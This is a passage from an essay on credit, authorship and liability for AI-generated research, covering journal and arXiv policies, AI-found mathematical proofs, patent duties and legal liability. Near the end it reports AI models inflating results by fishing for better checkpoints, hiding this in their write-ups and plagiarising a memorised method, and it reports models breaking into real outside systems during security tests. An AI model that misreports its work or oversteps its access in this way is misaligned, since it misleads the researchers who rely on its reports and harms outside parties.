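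On February 13, 2023, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, took the same position. COPE (2023) also argued that an AI tool cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements because it is not a legal entity. The European Patent Office's board had used similar reasoning when it held that an inventor must have legal capacity.

Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reports that the Science journals dropped their ban on AI-generated text in November 2023, provided that authors disclosed what AI they had used. The journals kept their ban on listing AI as an author.

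### An author has to be there afterwards

In law, an inventor's work is finished once the idea is complete. The Burroughs Wellcome scientists would have remained the inventors of the AZT treatment even if they had refused to discuss it again. But two of the four ICMJE criteria for authorship require a person to do something after the research is done, namely approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. A journal can therefore accept that an agent had the idea for the GM2A binder and still refuse to list the agent as an author.

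The employee who typed one line could qualify as an author through his work on the data, even if he did not conceive the molecule. If the agent also planned the tests and interpreted the results, however, the paper would have no qualified author. The employee could still review the draft, approve it and promise to answer for it, but the ICMJE says that general supervision and raising money are not enough to make someone an author. He would not meet the first criterion, and the agent, which might meet it, could not meet the last.

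In practice he would sign it, and the journal would probably never know. The ICMJE lets authors decide which of them qualify and sends disputes to their institution, because it does not consider this the editors' job. Patent offices trust applicants in much the same way.

### Sending AI-written papers to reviewers

In the best-known trial of AI-written papers, the developers of The AI Scientist-v2 submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2025 with the organisers' agreement. The system proposes ideas, runs machine-learning experiments and writes up the results. One paper scored high enough to be accepted, as Castellacci and colleagues also note, and the developers withdrew it as planned.

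People chose the three papers but did not write or edit them. The contributions statement in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) records that team members read and validated "many AI-generated papers" to select the submissions and checked the code behind them. The success rate of one in three therefore measures the system together with expert readers who rejected its weaker work. Journals also expect that selection from an accountable author, so the trial provides little evidence about papers that nobody has checked.

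By 2026, a paper made largely with agents could also be accepted at an ordinary conference. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes using an agent system to extend a method of training neural networks. The researchers verified and edited the manuscript, and ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted it as a main talk after outside review. The researchers describe the system as a tool and take responsibility for the paper's methods and claims.

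Agents4Science, held online on October 22, 2025, reversed the usual rule by requiring an AI system to be the first author and do a substantial part of the planning, research and writing. Humans could be co-authors. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), whose team submitted a paper there, calls it the first venue to require AI authorship. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), the organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, write that they wanted to study AI-led research in the open because researchers often hide how they use AI.

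The organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored each of the other 253 from one to six. A human expert then reviewed the 79 papers that averaged at least four, without seeing the models' reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

Authors had to state how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. They put the AI share at 95 percent or more at every stage in 23.3 percent of submissions and 14.9 percent of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this difference as a sign that better work involved more human guidance. That may be true, but with 48 accepted papers the drop amounts to about four papers, and authors estimated the AI shares themselves. Papers in which AI did more than half the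 work at every stage made up nearly equal shares of submissions (56.7 percent) and accepted papers (55.3 percent).

People contributed most to hypotheses and experimental design and left more of the analysis and writing to AI. An author who works this way may know very well why she asked the question but have little idea how the analysis produced the answer.

An automated search found at least one possibly invented reference in 142 of the 253 papers, which suggests that many human co-authors had not checked the final text. Some of these references may be real works that the search missed, but several authors reported invented references themselves. The AI reviewers were not entirely reliable either. Where a human also scored the paper, Gemini's scores differed from the human's by 2.73 points on average, while GPT-5's differed by 0.91. Acceptance at Agents4Science is not equivalent to acceptance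 at an established conference, but the experiment produced contribution statements far more detailed than most journals require.

### The rules in late 2026

These trials did not change the rule on authorship. In October 2026, the manuscript-review company Manusights checked the policies of 49 publishers and journals for *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (2026). None allowed AI authors; 45 ruled them out and four did not address the question. On disclosure, 44 policies required authors to report their use of AI, and three more covered only AI used in the research itself.

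ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* requires authors to describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper. They must report help with writing in the acknowledgements and help with data, analysis or figures in the methods. Failure to disclose may count as misconduct in some circumstances. Nair, writing for the publishing-services company Enago, reports that in August 2025 COPE made undisclosed AI involvement a ground for retraction.

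Publishers differ over whether authors should declare small uses of AI. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* exempt basic checks of grammar and spelling. Springer Nature used to exempt AI copy editing but now wants authors to declare it. According to Manusights, the Science journals don't ask authors to declare AI copy editing, but they require an editor's permission for AI-generated images.

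The differences over large uses of AI matter more for research by agents. Elsevier does not restrict AI in study design, coding or data analysis, as long as the methods section describes its use in enough detail to reproduce. But it considers using AI to generate sections of the manuscript inappropriate without a genuine intellectual contribution from the author. An agent may therefore be allowed to do more of the experiment than of the writing. This is a little odd, since a mistake in the analysis usually does more damage than a sentence written by AI.

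Springer Nature sorts uses of AI into green, amber and red in its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*. Suggesting an experimental approach is amber, so authors may use AI for this if they supervise, verify and disclose it. Presenting AI-generated hypotheses or conclusions "as human-derived" is red. That rule concerns honesty, but the guidance also states that AI "must not determine conclusions" and rates handing an author's responsibility to AI as red. If the agent interpreted the binding tests and the employee merely agreed, a full disclosure might show that the paper broke the rules. He would be in much the same position as Thaler, whose form failed because of his candid addendum.

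Journals have few ways to check whether authors follow these rules. Under the Royal Society's policy, *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*, editors and reviewers judge whether a disclosed use is appropriate, so the check depends on authors disclosing their use of AI.

Elsevier asks authors to keep their prompts, the AI's outputs and evidence of their own edits in case an editor wants to see them. But most authors who use AI apparently don't disclose it, so editors have no particular reason to ask them for these records.

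The large machine-learning conferences also hold human authors responsible for everything in a paper. ICLR's rules for 2026 required authors to disclose any use of a language model and let organisers reject a paper without review if its authors did not. For 2025, NeurIPS asked authors to disclose the use of a model only if it was an important or unusual part of the research method.

arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, has the toughest published penalty for unchecked AI output. It bars AI authors and holds each person who signs a paper fully responsible for its contents. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output (post reproduced in FlowingData, 2026). Such evidence includes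 invented references and a chatbot's remarks to its user left in the text. After the ban, authors must have their papers accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting them. According to daily.dev, a moderator flags the paper, a section chair confirms the evidence, and authors can appeal.

The main criticism of the ban is that it can't be enforced, as the Times Higher Education headline *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* puts it. The ban can catch people who leave obvious traces, and many Agents4Science authors might have been at risk. It will catch fewer people as agents learn to check their own references, even if their users understand the papers no better.

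On October 1, arXiv also began limiting each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at a time, with rejected papers counting toward the limit. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as in September 2024, and calls the limit a stopgap. Avasthi (2026) objects that the pace of published science now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. She argues that work done quickly with agents is still human science if people choose the questions and judge the results. The limit does affect careful and careless authors alike, but arXiv can't easily tell which authors judged the results themselves.

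### Whether an AI should receive scientific credit

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that scientific credit should follow causal intellectual contribution and that legal responsibility is a separate matter. King's group built Adam, a robotic system that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to decide between them, ran the experiments and revised its estimates. A paper that attributed one of those hypotheses to a person would misstate how the discovery was made, whoever was legally responsible for the robot.

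The opposing view is that credit means little if its recipient cannot defend the work. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) holds that authors need "authorial warrant", meaning enough access to the reasons behind a claim to justify it. It denies that a generative model can understand or defend its claims, or bear responsibility for them. The denial that a model can understand or defend its claims is getting harder to maintain, since an agent can now answer detailed questions about its work and sometimes supply a computer-checkable proof. The objection about responsibility does not depend on ability, because even an agent that defends a paper very well has no post to lose and no reputation it needs to protect.

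The paper also discusses Levy's (2025) objection that in very large collaborations, often no human can answer for the whole paper. If that doesn't disqualify the humans from authorship, he argues, it cannot by itself disqualify an AI, and one option is to require authors to answer only for their own part. The ICMJE's rules partly answer this objection, because authors are expected to know which co-authors are responsible for the other parts, so a reader with a question can eventually reach someone who did the work. If an agent did one part, the search may end with a person who only approved it.

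That reply also counts against some human authors. *When disclosure rules are not enough* concludes that controlling the design and approving the final version are not enough if a person cannot justify what the model contributed. The employee in the GM2A example might fail this test as clearly as the agent does.

The human has a better claim to credit in *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026). An agent did most of the work, measured by time, on a piece of scientific software, but the supervising physicist redesigned the architecture, rejected a patch that only adjusted the calibration, and identified the correct formula. The paper argues that credit should reflect how irreplaceable a contribution was, and that authorship should stay with the human until agents can question their own approach and defend the answer. By that standard the physicist deserves the credit, whereas almost anyone could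 have supplied the employee's one sentence.

Journals also sometimes credit people who cannot answer for a paper. They may list a researcher who died before publication, because leaving the name out would misrepresent who did the work, and the surviving co-authors answer questions. An AI system could be listed on the same terms, as it was at Agents4Science. But credit can still benefit a dead researcher's reputation, family and students, whereas an AI system gains nothing from it. King's remaining argument is that the record should be accurate, and a detailed contribution statement can achieve that without listing the system as an author.

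*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes how people take all the blame for AI-assisted work but share the praise with the system. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts COPE's rule against AI authors but argues that the rule overlooks new kinds of human work, such as overseeing models and setting their constraints. If nobody records that work, credit and money may go to too few people.

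Two proposals would record an AI's role in a paper and connect it to a person. *AICID* (2026) would give AI authors identifiers linked to their human operators, because papers by AIs otherwise look like papers by people and a ban on AI authors is hard to enforce. An operator who wanted to hide the AI could still leave it unregistered. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) would have papers list each kind of AI contribution, from suggesting hypotheses to analysing data, and name the human responsible for verifying it. This seems more useful because it requires authors to make public statements that can be shown to be wrong. The GM2A paper would have had to name someone responsible for verifying the agent's protein specifications, and the employee could not honestly have named himself.

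## How the discoveries of 2026 were credited

By the end of 2026, AI systems had settled several famous open problems in mathematics, and credit for the results was assigned in different ways. Patents seldom cover mathematics as such, so a mathematician's main reward for a proof is having their name on it. Journals don't accept AI systems as authors, but their rules don't apply to a proof that its finder posts on a website or a company announces itself. Sometimes people signed a paper and disclosed what the AI had done. Other times a company presented the result as the work of its own system, or a mathematician who had guided the AI shared the credit with it.

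### People sign and disclose

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The standard algorithm takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, and decades of research had improved on it only slightly. Finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network seemed to need about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. Computer scientists formalized both limits as hypotheses and used them to argue that many other problems were hard too. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with algorithms that take about *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> and *n*<sup>2.9995</sup> steps.

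The paper lists only two people as authors, but they write in the abstract that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm. An Anthropic employee, whom they don't name, had been using an internal model to study open problems in cryptography. The employee asked Claude to verify and improve some constructions that rely on the difficulty of a related problem about graphs. Claude instead found a fast algorithm for that problem. It produced 16 million tokens (fragments of words) in the session, with no human input.

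Anthropic showed the algorithm to the two computer scientists in September under a confidentiality agreement and offered to pay them. They report the offer but not whether they accepted it. They simplified the algorithm, changed its parameters and replaced one of Anthropic's steps with results already in the literature. They also derived a version that answers queries one at a time and used it to refute parts of three more conjectures. They take full responsibility for the paper.

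Alman and Vassilevska Williams are well placed to explain the proof. They had tried a similar approach with other algebraic identities and failed, so they could see what was different about the one that worked. A reader who doubts a step can write to either of them. The employee who set the task is not credited by name, which seems fair. The employee gave an instruction, as did the user who asked for a protein that binds GM2A, and Claude answered a different question from the one the employee had asked.

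Most disclosures concern smaller contributions. In *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026), an AI model suggested a proof technique for a special case, and the authors "digested that technique, simplified it" and worked with AI to extend it. They used a series of models, from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, and don't say which one suggested the technique. The acknowledgement in *Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* (2026) is more specific, listing three models and the sections each one worked on. In it, the authors state that they verified every algorithm, proof and cited result.

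In the same acknowledgement, the authors mention a competing paper with largely matching bounds that appeared while they were preparing theirs. They point out that they had submitted their work to a conference in October and used different techniques. The difference in techniques has become more important, because two groups that consult the same model could get the same idea from it without knowing of each other.

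### The company signs

OpenAI has announced some results as the work of its own models. OpenAI quotes the mathematician Noga Alon on a problem in combinatorial geometry that Paul Erdős used to mention in his lectures. Alon calls the solution "by the internal model of Open AI" an outstanding achievement, crediting the model and the company but no person.

The dispute over a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows how assigning credit can go wrong. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the velocity of a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had proved that it can if a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports the company's figures of about 10,000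 agents working at once, 2.7 million messages between them, and a proof after 88 hours.

OpenAI said it had started work on the problem on September 1 after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, of which this is one. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working privately on closely related questions for about a year. They used Claude, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and other models, and built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa. By Buckmaster's account, they had their key results on two simpler sets of fluid equations on August 15 and a machine-checked proof on August 22. They were still trying to turn the AI's arguments into readable papers when Buckmaster contacted an OpenAI mathematician on September 3.

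Buckmaster alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible joint paper because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck disputes Buckmaster's account of their conversations. Authorship rules leave this kind of decision to the authors themselves, assuming that they will compare what each person contributed, and a contributor's employer should make no difference.

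It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's system drew on the two men's unpublished work. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the company denied any connection. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not accessed the pair's private data. But it also said at first that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Popular AI found no evidence that OpenAI had trained the model behind the proof on their work. Two groups working from the same published research could also have reached similar results independently. But outsiders can't check, because only OpenAI knows what went into the model.

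Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, among them Terence Tao and Maryna Viazovska, signed a declaration on September 11 about competition between AI companies. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) summarises their complaint that the companies put speed ahead of verification, attribution and passing on understanding. The point about verification is the weakest in this case, because OpenAI released a version of the proof that a computer can check. The point about attribution is much stronger, because OpenAI's 88-hour effort began with a rumour that other people had reached the result first, and the company announced its own result three days after its agents finished.

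When a proof is credited to a company, readers know whom to blame and perhaps whom to sue, but have much less idea whom to ask for an explanation. OpenAI employs mathematicians who may understand the proof very well, but crediting "an internal system" does not commit any of them to explaining it, and they may leave the company.

### A named guide shares the credit

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes him as writing that he had discovered it "working with Claude". He released computer code but no paper, and said the proof took up more than 250,000 pages.

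Alpöge also described how he and Claude divided the work, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He started with an easier version of the setting and steered the work towards a version in which two ideas might combine. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. If this account is accurate, the human part was far larger than in the 3SUM case, and Alpöge was closer to the chemist who tells the agent where on GM2A the protein should bind than to the employee who types one line.

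Other people credited the proof more simply than Alpöge had. The next day, two organisations that maintain the proof-checking software endorsed it in a joint statement, which called it "Alpöge's proof" and congratulated him. *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (Faisal, 2026) quotes that statement but credits Claude in its headline.

He can presumably explain the strategy, but in late November nobody could yet explain the whole proof. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted at the time that the proof still lacked a complete human exposition.

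| Result | Who signed or announced it | What the AI did | What people did | Whom a reader can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | Found the central algorithm | Simplified and extended it, and took responsibility for the paper | Either author |
| Isolated perceptron solutions | The paper's human authors | Suggested a proof technique for a special case | Simplified the technique and extended it with AI | The authors |
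| Navier–Stokes equations | OpenAI | Found the proof with about 10,000 agents | Chose the problems to try and ran the system | The company |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, "working with Claude" | Made a crucial late suggestion | Guided the search | Alpöge, about the strategy |

### What a machine-checked proof settles

The 3SUM, Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs all exist in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of an argument. If the program accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether a person, an AI or a random process wrote it. Readers can therefore know that the Riemann proof is correct without trusting Alpöge or Claude, or reading its 17 million lines. This removes much of the usual work of vouching for a result. The GM2A binder has no such check, because a program cannot establish that a molecule behaves in a test tube as its designer expects.

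A person still has to confirm that the theorem stated in the code is the one people care about. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines the twenty-odd lines that state what the Riemann proof establishes. The line for the classical hypothesis comes from Lean's shared library, and others have checked it closely. Three other lines, which state a more general result, were new with the release. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes exceptions, so writing "at least" instead of "more than" would have made the statement false, and Lean would have rejected any proof of it. But Lean could accept a proof of a statement that excluded too much, leaving a true theorem that covers less than its title suggests.

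Something similar has already happened with another Millennium Prize Problem. The Yang–Mills problem is to construct a quantum field theory that meets certain axioms and has a "mass gap", meaning a lowest possible energy above that of empty space. According to MathWorld, a group that assessed a Lean submission on the problem reported a construction that satisfies the axioms, but the mass gap remains open.

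The Lean check of the 3SUM paper also covers only part of it. Anthropic ran the check after Alman and Vassilevska Williams had finished writing. The two researchers list the integer versions of the main theorems and one of the corollaries as checked, but not the query-answering version that they derived themselves or the algorithms for real numbers. Readers who use those unlisted results have to take the two researchers' word for them, as readers of papers traditionally have.

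Machine checking cannot establish where the ideas in a proof came from. Lean would accept the Navier–Stokes proof whether OpenAI's agents had worked everything out themselves or their model had absorbed the key step from somebody's private draft. Machine checking may even make credit disputes worse, since a company that is certain of a proof within days has less reason to spend months discussing it with the people whose work it resembles.

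### The Millennium Prizes

The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis each carry a $1 million prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a refereed publication of worldwide repute, remain in print for at least two years and gain general acceptance among mathematicians. Alpöge put his proof on his personal website, so the two years have not begun. Even if a journal published it in December 2026, he could not receive the prize before December 2028.

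The rules don't mention AI. They let the institute award a prize to "one person" or divide it among "multiple solvers of a Problem or their heirs". The reference to heirs suggests that the drafters meant human solvers, which would exclude Claude and probably OpenAI. But the institute alone interprets the rules, and it could give Alpöge the whole prize if it decided that guiding Claude amounted to solving the problem.

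The Navier–Stokes prize is harder to settle. OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the money, but the question remains open because the institute does not accept direct submissions and monitors the field itself. It would have to decide whether any person solved the problem. If it cannot decide whom to credit, it may award no prize.

The rules also direct the institute to consider whether a solution depends crucially on insights published earlier, and allow it to share the award with the people who published them. Córdoba and Martínez Zoroa could qualify under this rule. Buckmaster and Alpöge have a weaker case if their results were still unpublished when OpenAI released its proof. The rule reasonably encourages early publication, but it offers little to someone who spends a month making an AI's argument readable before publishing it, while a competitor's agents keep working.

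The Clay Mathematics Institute has not announced a decision on either prize. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026) called the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and said the institute would follow the struggle for "rigorous human understanding" of the proof. The update acknowledged that the prize rules date from a time when formal verification was far less developed. But it stood by their principles, which it said concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and on that view a Lean certificate is not enough. The institute places a high value on making the Riemann proof intelligible, but the rules offer whoever does so no obvious share of the money unless the institute counts them as a solver.

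### Dividing credit by traced contribution

Some researchers want to replace these all-or-nothing choices with shares of credit. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes research plans that would pass through long chains of people and agents, often at different institutions. Everyone in the chain would need compensation for their time, resources and contribution, so someone would have to price each contribution and assign credit for it. This is easiest to imagine for work that already has a price, such as a binding test at a contract laboratory.

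Credit for ideas is harder to divide, even with an excellent log. In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), the single human author traces nearly every result to a particular system. Codex found the first version of the upper bound, and Claude Opus found the first lower bound of the right order. Claude Opus later found the proofs that appear in the paper, building on earlier constructions by both. Codex extended the lower bound while assigned to check the paper for errors, and three of its four full audits found mistakes. The author started, stopped and redirected the work and edited the text. These details are not enough to assign each contributor a percentage of the credit. For example, Codex's first proof of the upper bound is no longer in the paper, and it is unclear how much credit a discarded proof deserves.

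The Shapley value is a standard way to calculate shares in game theory. If the contributors arrive in random order, each one's share is the probability that their arrival makes the result possible. If the GM2A binder needed both the agent and the one employee who could instruct it, each would get half. But if any of *n* employees could have typed the instruction, the agent's share rises to *n*/(*n* + 1), and each employee's falls to 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)). With 100 such employees, the agent gets about 99 percent and the one who typed the instruction gets about 0.01 percent.

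That result seems sensible, and it agrees with the view in *Physics Is All You Need?* that credit should reflect how hard a contributor is to replace. But the same calculation can also reduce the agent's share. If only one chemist knew which part of GM2A to target and ten rival models could have done the rest, she would get ten elevenths of the credit. The shares therefore depend on who else could have done the work, which a log does not record.

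A log also doesn't show what the model learned in training. Even if OpenAI published all 2.7 million messages between its agents, readers would not learn whether anything in the model's training came from Buckmaster and Alpöge. The published work of Córdoba and Martínez Zoroa is easier to credit, since anyone can compare it with the proof. A system of shares that counted only logged contributions would reward the company that ran the agents and leave out the mathematicians whose ideas the model had learned in training.

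Responsibility is divided differently from credit. The interleaving paper's author might deserve only a small share of the credit for its theorems, since the AI systems found them, but is still responsible for its mistakes, because a reader who finds one has nobody else to write to.

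## Who answers when AI-generated research is wrong or does harm

A reader who finds a mistake in an AI-generated proof can write to the person who signed it. That person's other obligations depend on whether they signed as an inventor or an author, and on whether the mistake hurt anybody. Suppose the agent in the GM2A case reported a stronger binding result than the tests supported, and the employee put it in both the patent application and the paper without noticing the error.

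### What an inventor swears to

In the United States, the employee must sign a declaration that he believes himself to be an original inventor of the claimed invention. The form includes a warning that a wilful false statement is a crime, punishable by a fine or up to five years in prison. If his lawyer tells him that reading the sequence on a screen counts as conception, and he believes it, his declaration is honest and therefore not a crime, even if a court later disagrees.

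He also owes the USPTO a duty of candour under its Rule 56, which requires inventors, patent lawyers and anyone else substantively involved in an application to disclose what they know to be material to whether the invention can be patented. The rule covers only individuals, and only what they know. If the agent read an earlier paper on a similar binder and left it out of its summary, neither the agent nor an employee who had never heard of the paper had a duty to disclose it.

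A breach of this duty matters most in litigation, where a competitor can accuse the patent's owner of inequitable conduct. In *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), the full Federal Circuit made that accusation much harder to prove. The case concerned blood sugar test strips. The applicant's lawyer and its research director had told the USPTO that an older patent required a protective membrane. They did not mention that the company had told the European Patent Office the membrane was optional.

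Under *Therasense*, the competitor must prove both materiality and intent by clear and convincing evidence. Information is normally material only if the USPTO would have refused the claim if it had known about it. Intent means the applicant knew of the information, knew it was material and deliberately withheld it. Gross negligence is not enough, and intent to deceive must be the single most reasonable inference from the evidence. If the competitor succeeds, the whole patent becomes unenforceable.

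Not disclosing the use of an agent therefore seldom breaches any of these duties. How an invention was made does not affect its patentability, so the agent's role is material only if it shows that the employee did not conceive the invention. A competitor would first have to establish that the employee did not conceive it, which is an unsettled question, and then prove that the employee knew he was not the inventor.

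An active lie is riskier, because if he swears in an affidavit that he worked out the sequence himself, a court can treat the lie as material without asking whether it changed the examiner's decision. In *PerSeptive v. Pharmacia* (2000), the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that patents were unenforceable because the applicants had misled the USPTO about what outside collaborators contributed.

The inflated binding result would probably have no such consequence, because the employee did not know about it. The application must still describe the protein well enough for a skilled reader to make and use it, and a claim that fails this requirement is invalid. Applicants may include predicted experiments if they don't present them as completed. An agent drafting the application could easily describe a planned test in the past tense. If the employee missed that error, he was careless, but *Therasense*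 requires an intent to deceive.

None of these duties concerns whether the protein is safe. The Federal Circuit held in *In re Brana* (1995), a case about anti-tumour compounds, that applicants do not need approval from the US drug regulator, the FDA, to show that a compound is useful. A patent doesn't give anyone permission to sell a drug either. An inventor meets her duties under patent law if she describes a molecule accurately and truthfully swears that she conceived it, even if the molecule is toxic.

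### When the agent's write-up misleads

Research-misconduct rules deal more directly with false results. For research funded by the US Public Health Service, misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication is making up results, and falsification includes omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research. These acts are misconduct only if a person commits them intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and honest error does not count. The version institutions have had to follow since January 2026 defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

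A test by the research group Epoch AI shows that these definitions fit an agent awkwardly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used for training AI. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after the researchers adjusted for its slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

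Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets a useless method look good by chance. The transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measurements, while Sol left its own out entirely. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the earlier work their methods drew on.

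A doctoral student who did this would probably face an inquiry for falsification, but the models cannot, because the rules apply only to people. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently. A misconduct panel would have to settle that question if a person had done the same.

The inquiry would therefore focus on whoever published the write-up. A user who read the transcript and submitted the paper anyway acted knowingly. One who repeated the experiment, happened to see the same false gain and published it made an honest error. Many users would fall between the two because they read a fluent report but didn't open the log.

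Whether that is reckless depends on how specific a "known risk" has to be. Researchers who tested agents have published warnings that the agents overstate their results, but a university might decide that a general warning does not make the risk known in a particular project. It should count as known when the paper's main claim depends on the agent's own account. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* cites an evaluation of two automated research systems that found cherry-picked benchmarks, test data leaking into training, misused metrics and favourable results selected after the fact. The evaluators needed the logs and code to detect these faults, which they could easily have missed in the finished papers, so even a careful reading of an agent's paper is a weak check.

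Plagiarism raises a similar difficulty. In a later run of the Epoch AI test, GPT-6 Astra had apparently memorised the human paper. It built its own method on a partial copy of the published method and did not mention the source. A user who published that write-up would have taken other people's idea without crediting them, perhaps unknowingly, though a literature search might have found the original.

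Hiding the agent's involvement is not misconduct under the American definition if the reported results are accurate and the ideas are properly credited, although a journal may still object. The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, revised in 2023, however, lists hiding the use of AI in drafting publications as an unacceptable practice.

### Paying for the damage

Neither patent law nor the misconduct rules compensate people who are harmed. If patients sued over injuries from a medicine based on the GM2A protein, the main questions would be whether the company that sold it had tested it properly and warned of risks it knew or should have known about. The company could not defend itself by saying that an agent designed the molecule. Patients would be less likely to win a suit against the agent's developer, because the company and regulators would have spent years testing the protein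 after the agent proposed it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent does damage during the research. Suppose, as before, that an agent searching for binding data damages another laboratory's database. That laboratory could claim that the employee was negligent if he gave the agent passwords it did not need or ignored a warning. His employer would normally be liable for his negligence, and also for its own if it set no limits on what agents could do. But the employer would not automatically be liable for the AI agent's actions as it would be for a worker's negligence. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not an "agent" in the legal sense.

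If the employee and the company both took reasonable care, the laboratory would have to pursue the developer, either for negligence in training and testing the model or for selling a defective product. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill whose text appears on congress.wiki, would generally require proof that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. The laboratory might argue that the agent should have asked a person before changing any records, but as an outsider it would struggle to show that the developer could have made the agent do this reliably.

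In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan proposes an easier route. When a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of legitimate safety expectations, the case could go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Wrecking a stranger's database fits this proposal well, but overstating a binding result fits less clearly. Fraud is also an intentional wrong, but it may be impossible to prove that the agent meant to deceive.

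EU member states have until December 9, 2026, to adopt the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. The directive would not help the laboratory, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes data used for professional purposes. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules after incidents involving agents, some of which occurred during testing and before any commercial release.

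Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic published an explanation and judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Since Anthropic was testing its own models, it was fairly obvious who should explain the incidents, although an explanation does not pay for repairs. If a drug company had been using the same models to study proteins, the company, its employee and Anthropic could each have blamed the others.

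### The proposals in Congress

The Trump administration wants to rely on lawsuits to keep AI safe. In theory, as Lawfare explains, the prospect of damages and costly settlements gives companies a reason to adopt safer practices. But Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt whether American law covers rogue agents at all. If victims have no workable claim against a developer, lawsuits cannot deter it much.

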